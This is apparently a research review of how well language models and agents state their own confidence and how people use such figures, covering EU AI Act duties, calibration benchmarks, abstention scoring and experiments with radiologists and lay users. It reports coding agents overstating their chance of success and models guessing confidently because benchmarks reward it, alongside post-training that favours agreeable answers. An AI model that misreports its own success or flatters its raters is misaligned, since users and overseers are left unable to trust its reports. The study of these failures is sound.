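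| Annex XI | Details of the model, its training and its energy use, plus evaluation results for models with systemic risk | Evaluation criteria, metrics and methods for identifying limitations |
| Code of Practice | Ways to meet these duties, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security | Hallucination and unreliable performance count among possible sources of systemic risk |

A provider could report calibration results under several of these headings, and poor calibration is arguably a limitation that companies building on the model should know about. But the provider chooses the metrics, and the documentation in Annex XI goes to authorities on request. The evaluations under Article 55 concern systemic risks, such as help with large cyberattacks, rather than error rates on ordinary questions, such as those about tax.

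The Commission published the voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, companies should leave a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, because their risk assessments and safeguards may be less reliable than they think. The margin addresses confidence in the assurance process, not confidence in the model's outputs.

Harmonised standards do not fill the gap either. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament. It presents the Code as a comparable tool for compliance, but following the Code brings no presumption of conformity.

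The accuracy and oversight rules apply to a general-purpose model only when it is part of a system whose *intended purpose* is high-risk. The intended purpose is the one the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A software company that builds an applicant-ranking tool on someone else's language model is the provider of a high-risk system and must declare the tool's accuracy. The model's developer takes on the same duties if it advertises its own chatbot for selecting job applicants.

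An employer can also become a provider without writing any software. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that deployers who repurpose another company's system for a high-risk use take on the provider's obligations. An employer that adopts an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants would have to test it, document it and declare its accuracy. The original provider normally has to help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A chatbot that helps someone with a tax return or a contract usually has no high-risk purpose, so Articles 13 to 15 do not apply, even if it gives a wrong answer confidently.

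The company with the duty may therefore know little about the model. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. For the ranking tool, the agreement could include the probabilities that the language model computes for its possible answers. If it does not, the software company has to estimate confidence from outside the model, for instance with an uncertainty wrapper calibrated on its own labelled applications.

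## How well general-purpose models report their own confidence

A company that builds an applicant-ranking tool on someone else's language model could ask the model to state its confidence in each answer as a percentage. The company has to decide what these percentages refer to before it can test them, because the model's output can be right or wrong at several levels.

### From one token to a long task

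A language model writes text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, usually with the same softmax formula that classifiers use. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) sets out in logarithmic form:

$$P(t_1 \dots t_m) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1})$$

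The probability a model assigns to an answer is the chance that it writes exactly that text, which differs from the chance that the text is true. This probability can understate the model's confidence in a claim. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give 60% to "Canberra", 30% to "The capital is Canberra" and 8% to "It's Canberra". All three make the same claim, so that claim gets 98% in total. The probability can also overstate confidence. If a model has begun a biography with "born in Man", it may give "chester" 99% even though the person was born in Leeds, because the 99% reflects only how the word is likely to be completed.

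| Level | What a confidence figure estimates |
|---|---|
| Next token | Whether text like the training data would continue this way |
| One claim | Whether the statement is true |
| Whole answer | Whether every claim in it is true |
| Long task | Whether the finished work does its job |

Confidence should fall quickly from one level to the next. If an answer makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, all of them are true only about 36% of the time. An *agent*, a model that carries out a task through actions such as editing files, may need 100 steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the result, the task succeeds with probability

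$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

For a 90% success rate, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

The steps in a real task are rarely independent. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task could succeed in anywhere from 0% to 99% of runs. The rate would be 99% if all the failures fell in the same runs, and 0% if each step failed in a different hundredth of the runs. Agents can also repair some of their mistakes. Anyone who wants a confidence figure for whole tasks therefore has to test it on whole tasks.

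Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can appear to detect failures when it mostly measures the length of the run. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a check that replaced the agent's confidence figures with random numbers between 0 and 1. The product of five such numbers averages 1/32 and the product of 20 averages about one in a million, so long runs get low scores whatever happened in them. If long runs also fail more often, low scores will tend to coincide with failures. The size of this effect varied between benchmarks and was small on one of them, REAL.

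### Four ways to obtain a figure

| Method | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none, if the provider reveals them | They depend on wording, and later training can distort them |
| Confidence stated in words or numbers | A few extra tokens | It is high for nearly every answer |
| Agreement among repeated samples | One full answer per sample, plus a comparison | The model repeats the same mistake |
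| Trained estimator | Labelled answers, and for some methods access to the model's internals | It becomes unreliable on new kinds of question |

Token probabilities are easiest to use when the answer is a single letter, as in a multiple-choice test, because there is only one way to write it. OpenAI tested this case in its 2023 report on GPT-4, using questions with the options A to D. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the charts. The model was well calibrated after *pretraining*, the first stage, in which it learned to predict text. Calibration was worse after *post-training*, which turns a text predictor into an assistant and in GPT-4's case included reinforcement learning.

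Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining favours calibration because it penalises a model by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual text. A model that systematically gave too much probability to some group of texts could lower its penalty by scaling those probabilities down, so training tends to remove the excess. Reinforcement learning rewards good outputs and does not correct the probabilities in this way. The GPT-4 charts are too old to describe current models, but they show that a model can be well calibrated after pretraining and lose that calibration before release.

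Any model can be asked to state its confidence as a percentage, even if its provider reveals no probabilities, but that percentage is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they express it. The paper promotes a rival kind of model, but measurements on small models fit its argument. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. The entropy of their token probabilities, which measures how widely the probability is spread, separates right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does.

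*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of the models it examined contained a well-calibrated signal of accuracy that their stated confidence did not reflect. Stated confidence followed a different internal direction, and the cosine similarity between the two was below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). Reading the accuracy signal and steering the stated percentage to match it substantially reduced calibration error. An outside company that can only send prompts and receive text cannot use this method and would need something like an uncertainty wrapper.

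Repeated sampling also needs no access to the model's internals. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Anyone comparing the answers could have seen that it was guessing. They also asked for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials the model always answered 2 or 3, though the right answer is 1. If both numbers were equally likely, two samples would agree half the time, always on a wrong answer.

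### Stated confidence in recent tests

Measurements from 2026 cover different models and tasks, and results are better for short multiple-choice questions than for long tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 questions, had them state their confidence, and computed Brier scores. Two models scored better than the human tester. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally improved calibration, but newer models were not always better, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

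Several of the 15 did worse than a "calibrated-random baseline" despite reasonable accuracy. Overconfidence can cause this. On questions with four options, someone who guesses at random and always states 25% gets a Brier score of 0.19, while a model that is right 70% of the time but always states 95% gets 0.27, which is worse. The benchmark is small, though, and a comparison with one human tester is weak evidence of human-level calibration.

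Coding agents' confidence estimates were much further off. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require agents to change several files in a software project. After each attempt, an agent using the same model estimated the chance that the work would pass the task's tests. That agent could read the files but not the test results.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Gap in percentage points |
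|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 34 |

The expected calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and average success, so here it was at least 0.34 for every model. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* reports errors from 0.24 to 0.66 for agents based on GPT-5.1, across five benchmarks and three ways of eliciting confidence. The agents were overconfident in every combination of benchmark and method.

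In the coding study, an adversarial review, which prompts the agent to look for faults, lowered the rate of overconfident failures from 72% to 45%. But asking for more information about uncertainty can reduce task success. In the GPT-5.1 study, which also covered four other models, average task success fell from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with the most elaborate one.

These agents ran on models from 2025, and better models could close the gap without getting better at self-assessment. If a later version completed 75% of the tasks and still estimated 73% on average, its overall gap would be only two points.

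Later studies give mixed results on discrimination. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories on questions that require searching for evidence. The models routinely stated 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated confidence in that range for almost all its answers, while Anthropic's Fable 5 gave a wider spread of figures. It is hard to check whether the wider spread reflects better discrimination when there are few low figures. In one condition, Fable 5 stated confidence below 60% for only one answer, which was right.

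*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested a model's forecasts of its own success on a much harder task. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra selected 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling, and forecast its success on each. After an audit removed 13, it tried to settle the other 87. Its forecasts had an AUC of 0.714, which means that a conjecture it settled had a higher forecast than one it failed to settle about 71% of the time. A mathematician could use such forecasts to choose which conjecture to try first, but the AUC does not show whether the forecasts were calibrated.

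*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could recognise a teenager's writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. The models that most often mistook a writing style for a sign of age stated confidence between 73% and 88%. With three of the models, a company that sent low-confidence answers to human reviewers would have sent them the answers more likely to be right. Few companies need to guess an author's age, but the result shows that a confidence output that works on one task can be higher for wrong answers on another. General-purpose models are especially exposed to this problem because their users choose the tasks.

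### Abstention on factual questions

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

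The leading models differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The denominator is different for each model, because it contains only the questions that model failed to answer correctly. For three of the models, the published accuracy and net scores (right answers minus wrong ones) allow a rough breakdown per 100 questions:

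| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Share of full answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

On questions like these, a full answer from Claude Opus 5.5 has a one in five chance of being wrong, compared with about one in 24 for Gemini 4 Argon. But Claude Opus 5.5 answers 17 more questions correctly.

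None of these figures measures calibration, because the formula doesn't use stated confidence. A model that refused every question would have a perfect rate of zero. A model that attempted every question and marked its doubtful answers "30% sure" would be perfectly calibrated on those answers if 30% of them were right, but its hallucination rate would be 100% if graders counted each miss as incorrect. The rate also doesn't show how many of the questions a model declined it could have answered correctly.

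Abstention can change quickly between releases. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The firm then removed questions that had become too easy, and GPT-6 Astra scored 50% on the new set. The increase to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later was therefore not a result of the new questions. The 41-point drop with little change in accuracy suggests that how often a model guesses depends heavily on its training, not only on how much it knows.

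### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues offer a two-part explanation, the first part of which concerns pretraining. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only from a text that mentions it. A well-calibrated text predictor that has never seen the date spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. Those probabilities are correct, but any date the model writes has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong.

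Their theorem generalises this by treating the model as a judge. The judge receives a mixture of valid statements and random errors, half of each, and accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the judge's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then the model's own rate of false statements is at least

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

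Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration at the threshold. For the unknown birthday, the judge does no better than chance, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. With one right date, 364 wrong ones and no miscalibration, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches the guesser's actual error rate.

How often this happens depends on how many facts are missing from the training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which uses the share of facts seen exactly once to approximate the share never seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

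The theorem implies that a model that avoids these errors by saying "I don't know" must have a large $\delta$, so in this sense a trustworthy assistant should be badly calibrated. This is not an argument against calibrated output confidence, because the theorem is about how likely a model is to write a text, while output confidence is about how likely the text is to be true. An assistant that shifts probability from the 365 dates to "I don't know" matches its training data less closely but is more reliable about birthdays.

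Kalai and colleagues also argue that the guessing survives post-training because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this grading. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing scores higher on average whenever $p$ is above zero.

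A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, guessing pays only when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

To set the threshold at a chosen confidence $t$, the tester sets the penalty to $t/(1-t)$. A threshold of 75% therefore needs a penalty of 3, though the 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 in one place. The prompts in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) use penalties of up to 100, at which an answer is worth giving only if it has more than a 99% chance of being right.

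The choice of penalty can decide which model comes first. Applying four penalties to the breakdown above gives these approximate scores per 100 questions:

| Penalty per wrong answer | Guessing pays above | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 65 | 58 | 48 |
| 1 | 50% | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 13 | 44 | 42 |
| 9 | 90% | −91 | 16 | 29 |

Each of the three models scores highest under at least one of these rules. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Claude Opus 5.5, which might have declined more questions if it had been told in the prompt that the penalty was 9.

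Because of that possibility, Kalai and colleagues want tests to include their penalties in the prompt, which they call an *open rubric*. A tester can then raise the penalty and see whether the model abstains more. In their 2025 paper, they call the desired result *behavioural calibration*, which means the model answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and abstains when it is below. This tests calibration without asking for a percentage, which avoids awkward answers such as "I'm 1/365 certain".

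A later version of the work includes an experiment. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave the 4,326 factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared the models' ordinary answers with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, checks whether the two answers agree and abstains if they do not. Without a stated penalty, the safeguard reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With open rubrics and penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, and the safeguard improved the score every time. (At a penalty of zero, it chose the better of the two answers.)

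The models still abstained far too rarely. Kalai and colleagues report that, at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that a model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it attempted, despite the instruction in the prompt to guess only when more than 75% confident.

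### Replies and attempts at training

The argument about guessing is mathematically sound, but it is less clear how much of the problem it explains. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents it alongside two other explanations. The first is that post-training rewards responses that human raters like, and raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them. A new scoring rule for benchmarks would not remove that source of error. The second is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no computable model can be right on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that errors are inevitable only for a model that has to answer. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers could say "I don't know" to everything else and never make a false statement.

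*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts the argument but separates two ways scoring can affect a model. A leaderboard influences which finished models look good enough to release, while training on benchmark-style problems affects the model more directly. When developers use reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems and reward only answers that match the correct number, the model gains nothing by admitting that it cannot solve one. The incentive to guess is also stronger for multiple-choice questions, where a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, than for open questions, where a guess without any knowledge earns almost nothing.

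In the AA-Omniscience results, models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI guess on anywhere from 4% to 59% of the questions they fail to answer correctly. Because these companies compete on many of the same benchmarks, such a wide range suggests that their own choices matter too, not just their common incentives. Those incentives are also changing a little, as AA-Omniscience, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer, is now one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's main index. Its scoring rewards guessing only when a model is more than 50% confident, which is still a low bar for medical or legal questions.

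Training experiments suggest that developers can change this behaviour. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), models were rewarded for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.25, the best policy is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds 25%. Moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

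*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained the model's stated confidence instead. After training, the model gave low confidence to most of its wrong answers, and its reasoning accuracy did not fall. It also gave lower confidence to right answers than before, so a user with a fixed threshold would send more of them to review. The paper concludes that the confidence signal was already present in the pretrained model and that training improved how the model converts it into a stated figure, which is consistent with the separate internal directions described earlier.

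The drawback of rewarding a general-purpose model for abstaining is that it builds in a single confidence threshold for every use. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. A model trained to answer whenever its confidence exceeds 25% would be tolerable for the acronym but dangerous for the elevator. An open rubric or a calibrated percentage would let the person who knows the use set the threshold, if the model's confidence is well calibrated on that kind of question.

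## What people do when they are shown a confidence figure

A person who sets a threshold for a particular use still has to read the model's confidence, weigh it against other information and act on the result. In experiments with doctors and ordinary users, much of the benefit of a good confidence figure is lost when people do this.

### Radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each possible finding, they used a slider to state how likely it was, then decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

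Every radiologist worked with and without two kinds of help. One was the patient's clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. The other was a list of probabilities from CheXpert, a neural network trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. CheXpert used only the image. Before starting, the radiologists learned how accurate CheXpert was and looked at its output for 50 sample patients. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged judgment of five experienced specialists.

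By this measure, CheXpert did better than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, and a statistical formula that combined its probability with a radiologist's own estimate reached 0.88. Seeing the probabilities could therefore have made radiologists more accurate, but on average it did not, even though the gap between their estimates and CheXpert's shrank by about 18%. Seeing the patient's clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

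Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Seeing the AI's figure helped people when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but made them do worse when it gave a middling probability. The harm is odd, because a middling probability correctly signals that the AI is unsure, and someone who used it properly would do no worse on average after seeing it.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the harm to two errors, underweighting and double counting. In the model that fits their data best, a radiologist's own estimate $h$, the AI's probability $a$ and the condition's base rate $r$ produce a final estimate $p$ as follows, provided the AI's figure is calibrated:

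$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.88\,\log\frac{h}{1-h} + 0.26\left(\log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{r}{1-r}\right)$$

If the radiologist and the AI had independent information, both weights should be 1, but the AI's evidence received a weight of only 0.26. The double counting occurs in the second term, which is the same whether or not the radiologist has already used the evidence behind the AI's figure.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist who knows this patient's history estimates 5%, and the AI reports 40%. The formula gives about 11%. If the AI has detected something new, the right answer is 24%, and the radiologist has adjusted too little. But if the AI is reacting to a shadow that the radiologist has already seen and attributed to an old injury, its figure adds no information and the right answer is still 5%.

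Underweighting alone would only make the AI less useful, but double counting can move an estimate in the wrong direction, which explains why some radiologists did worse with the AI's help. Low effort is a less likely explanation, because bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. Distrust doesn't explain much either, because only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, a 2026 paper that re-analyses the radiology data alongside its own experiment, also finds that people give AI advice too little weight.

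Individual results varied widely around the averages, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI. Still, after including the cost of radiologists' time, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction.

### A risk score that assigned the readers

In the AI group of MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, an AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, according to Lund University. In traditional screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI also marked suspicious findings in the images.

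Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, mainly measured *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women and found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). Earlier analyses found that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44%, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

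The published rates allow an estimate of the number of women behind them:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | about 340 | about 260 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening detected | about 80% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The last row and the 73.8% come from the medical reference service epocrates.

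The reduction in readings follows almost directly from the rule. If two radiologists read the 100 mammograms with high scores out of 1,000, and one reads each of the other 900, they perform 1,100 readings. That is 45% fewer than the 2,000 needed for two radiologists to read every mammogram.

The effect on interval cancers is less certain. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* attributes a 12% reduction in diagnoses in the following years to AI. The difference is about 11 women, which chance could easily produce. The trial supports a weaker conclusion, that screening with AI was no worse by this measure.

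Screening with AI also detected about 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been found within two years without AI. Early treatment may have helped some of these women, while others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

In MASAI, a rule based on the risk score determined how many people should read a scan, so radiologists didn't have to combine the score with their own estimates to decide. Because the rule treated equal scores equally, researchers could measure its effect on work and on missed cancers. Like the switch that stops a robot arm, such a rule needs scores that discriminate between higher and lower risk, but the scores don't need to be calibrated. When radiologists are given a probability instead, its use can vary between radiologists and from one patient to the next.

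MASAI is not directly comparable with the chest X-ray experiment because the diseases, AI systems and measures of success all differed. MASAI's radiologists also saw the AI's marks, so some of the benefit may have come from what they were shown. A radiologist who knew that a scan had only one reader could also have inferred that its score was low. MASAI shows that a fixed rule can work in practice, but it doesn't show that displaying the same score to radiologists would have failed.

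### When calibrated confidence is not enough

Calibrated confidence can lead to poor decisions even when a person reasons sensibly and avoids double counting. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved this for yes-or-no decisions in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They assume that higher confidence, whether the person's own or the AI's, never makes the person less likely to act. For example, a doctor who would treat a patient at 70% should also treat at 80%. They prove that in some situations no strategy of this kind gives the best results, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence rises with the true risk.

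In an invented example of how this can happen, a radiologist and an AI look at the same X-rays of 400 patients. Old scars can mislead both. The radiologist also knows the patients' symptoms, while the AI can pick up faint signs that the radiologist misses.

| | AI reports 40% | AI reports 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist doubtful | 5 of 100 are ill | 90 of 100 are ill |
| Radiologist fairly sure | 75 of 100 are ill | 30 of 100 are ill |
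| All patients | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, and patients are ill slightly more often when the radiologist is fairly sure. But when both are confident, the reason is usually a scar. The best policy is to treat patients when exactly one of the two is confident, which is right for 330 of the 400. No sensible radiologist would discover that policy, because it means withholding treatment when both think the patient is probably ill. The best policy that avoids this is to treat when at least one is confident, which is right for 290.

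The alternative that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose is *human-alignment*. It requires that the true probability never falls when one party's confidence rises and the other's stays the same or rises too. They measure the worst violation by the maximum alignment error:

$$\text{MAE} = \max_{h \le h',\; a \le a'} \bigl[q(h, a) - q(h', a')\bigr]$$

Here $q(h, a)$ is the share of patients who are ill when the person's confidence is $h$ and the AI's is $a$. In the example, the error is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60.

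Developers can achieve alignment by calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's own confidence, a form of *multicalibration*. The AI would then report 5% or 90% for patients the radiologist doubts, and 75% or 30% for the others. A radiologist who simply treated everyone above 50% would always make the best decision. However, the radiologist has to give the system an opinion first, and developers need enough labelled cases for every level of confidence. The radiologist must also resist adjusting the new figure, which already accounts for that opinion.

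The 2023 paper tested the idea on 15,063 existing predictions by 471 people on four tasks. With the AI's help, people did better than the AI alone on only one task, recognising American cities, which also had the lowest alignment error. The tasks differed in other ways too, and the paper advises caution.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez later ran an experiment with 703 people, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a randomly drawn card was red or black. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. In the three main groups, the AI was perfectly calibrated, but the researchers varied its alignment by biasing which cards participants saw.

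When their first guess was the worse bet, participants with a better-aligned AI ended on the better bet at least 15 percentage points more often. A fourth group had the badly aligned AI after multicalibration, which cut its maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 but improved decisions by only about two points. The researchers expect a finer correction with more data to help more, but so far the evidence that misalignment does harm is stronger than the evidence that multicalibration helps.

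Conformal prediction sets give people a shortlist of answers instead of a percentage, and the shortlist contains the true answer at a chosen rate. Suppose a person choosing among ten answers is right 60% of the time. The AI's shortlist includes the true answer 95% of the time, and when it does, the person picks correctly in 80% of cases. If the person must choose from the shortlist, accuracy rises to 76%. The conformal guarantee covers only the 95%, so the 80% has to come from tests with the actual users. If people may also choose an answer that is not on the list, they again have to weigh the AI's evidence against their own to decide when to overrule it.

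### Readers of language model answers

Users of language models usually see words instead of a probability. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people could not answer from memory. Everyone could search the web. One group worked without AI, and the others saw AI answers, half of them wrong, based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot. In two of the AI groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" in one group and "It's not clear, but it seems" in the other.

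First-person hedges raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. The impersonal ones had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. People without AI did best, at 74.2%. A breakdown by whether the AI was right helps to explain these results:

| What participants saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
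| AI with first-person hedges: answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| AI with first-person hedges: answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |

The AI did harm overall because it was wrong half the time. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate system, the AI that never hedged would start to help once it was right on about 75% of questions.

The hedges helped even though they contained no information about which answers were wrong. Some of the improvement appeared on answers without a hedge, so the hedges seem to have made people more careful in general. If people had reacted the same way to an AI that hedged on every wrong answer and no right one, their accuracy would have been only about three points higher than with random hedges. People might rely more on hedges that proved informative, but this experiment could not show that. Kim and colleagues advise regulators to avoid "blanket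 requirements on uncertainty expression" until there is more research.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. The 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' computed probabilities, which participants did not see, separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants' estimates had an AUC of only about 0.6, not far above chance. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors.

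The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". In the cases where the phrase matched the model's computed confidence, readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most readers knew little about the subjects. When readers overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful does little for a reader who has no better source. Kim's participants could search the web, which may be why hedges helped them.

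Small changes in wording can also matter. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so only the large differences are informative. Still, a developer who translates 80% into words could find that people respond very differently to two phrases that look similar.

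Numerical scores do not necessarily work better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or text with darker shading on words the model had given a lower probability.

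| Display | Agreed with the AI | Right answers | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays changed accuracy significantly. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, even though a word's probability is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. The diagram reduced the share of answers for which people opened a link from 56% to 32%, and web searches from 34% to 25%. People apparently used the scores instead of looking things up. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select answers with good confidence scores, and they note that such scores are often too high when the model is wrong. The study therefore fairly tests common methods but does not show what well-calibrated scores would do.

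People can also rely on an AI too little. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a difficult task in which participants were right 37% of the time on their own and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so those who believed this could have expected to do much better by copying its answers. Explanations then made participants more confident but no more accurate. A display that makes everyone more cautious about relying on the AI would help Kim's participants but could hurt these.

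### From one session to years of use

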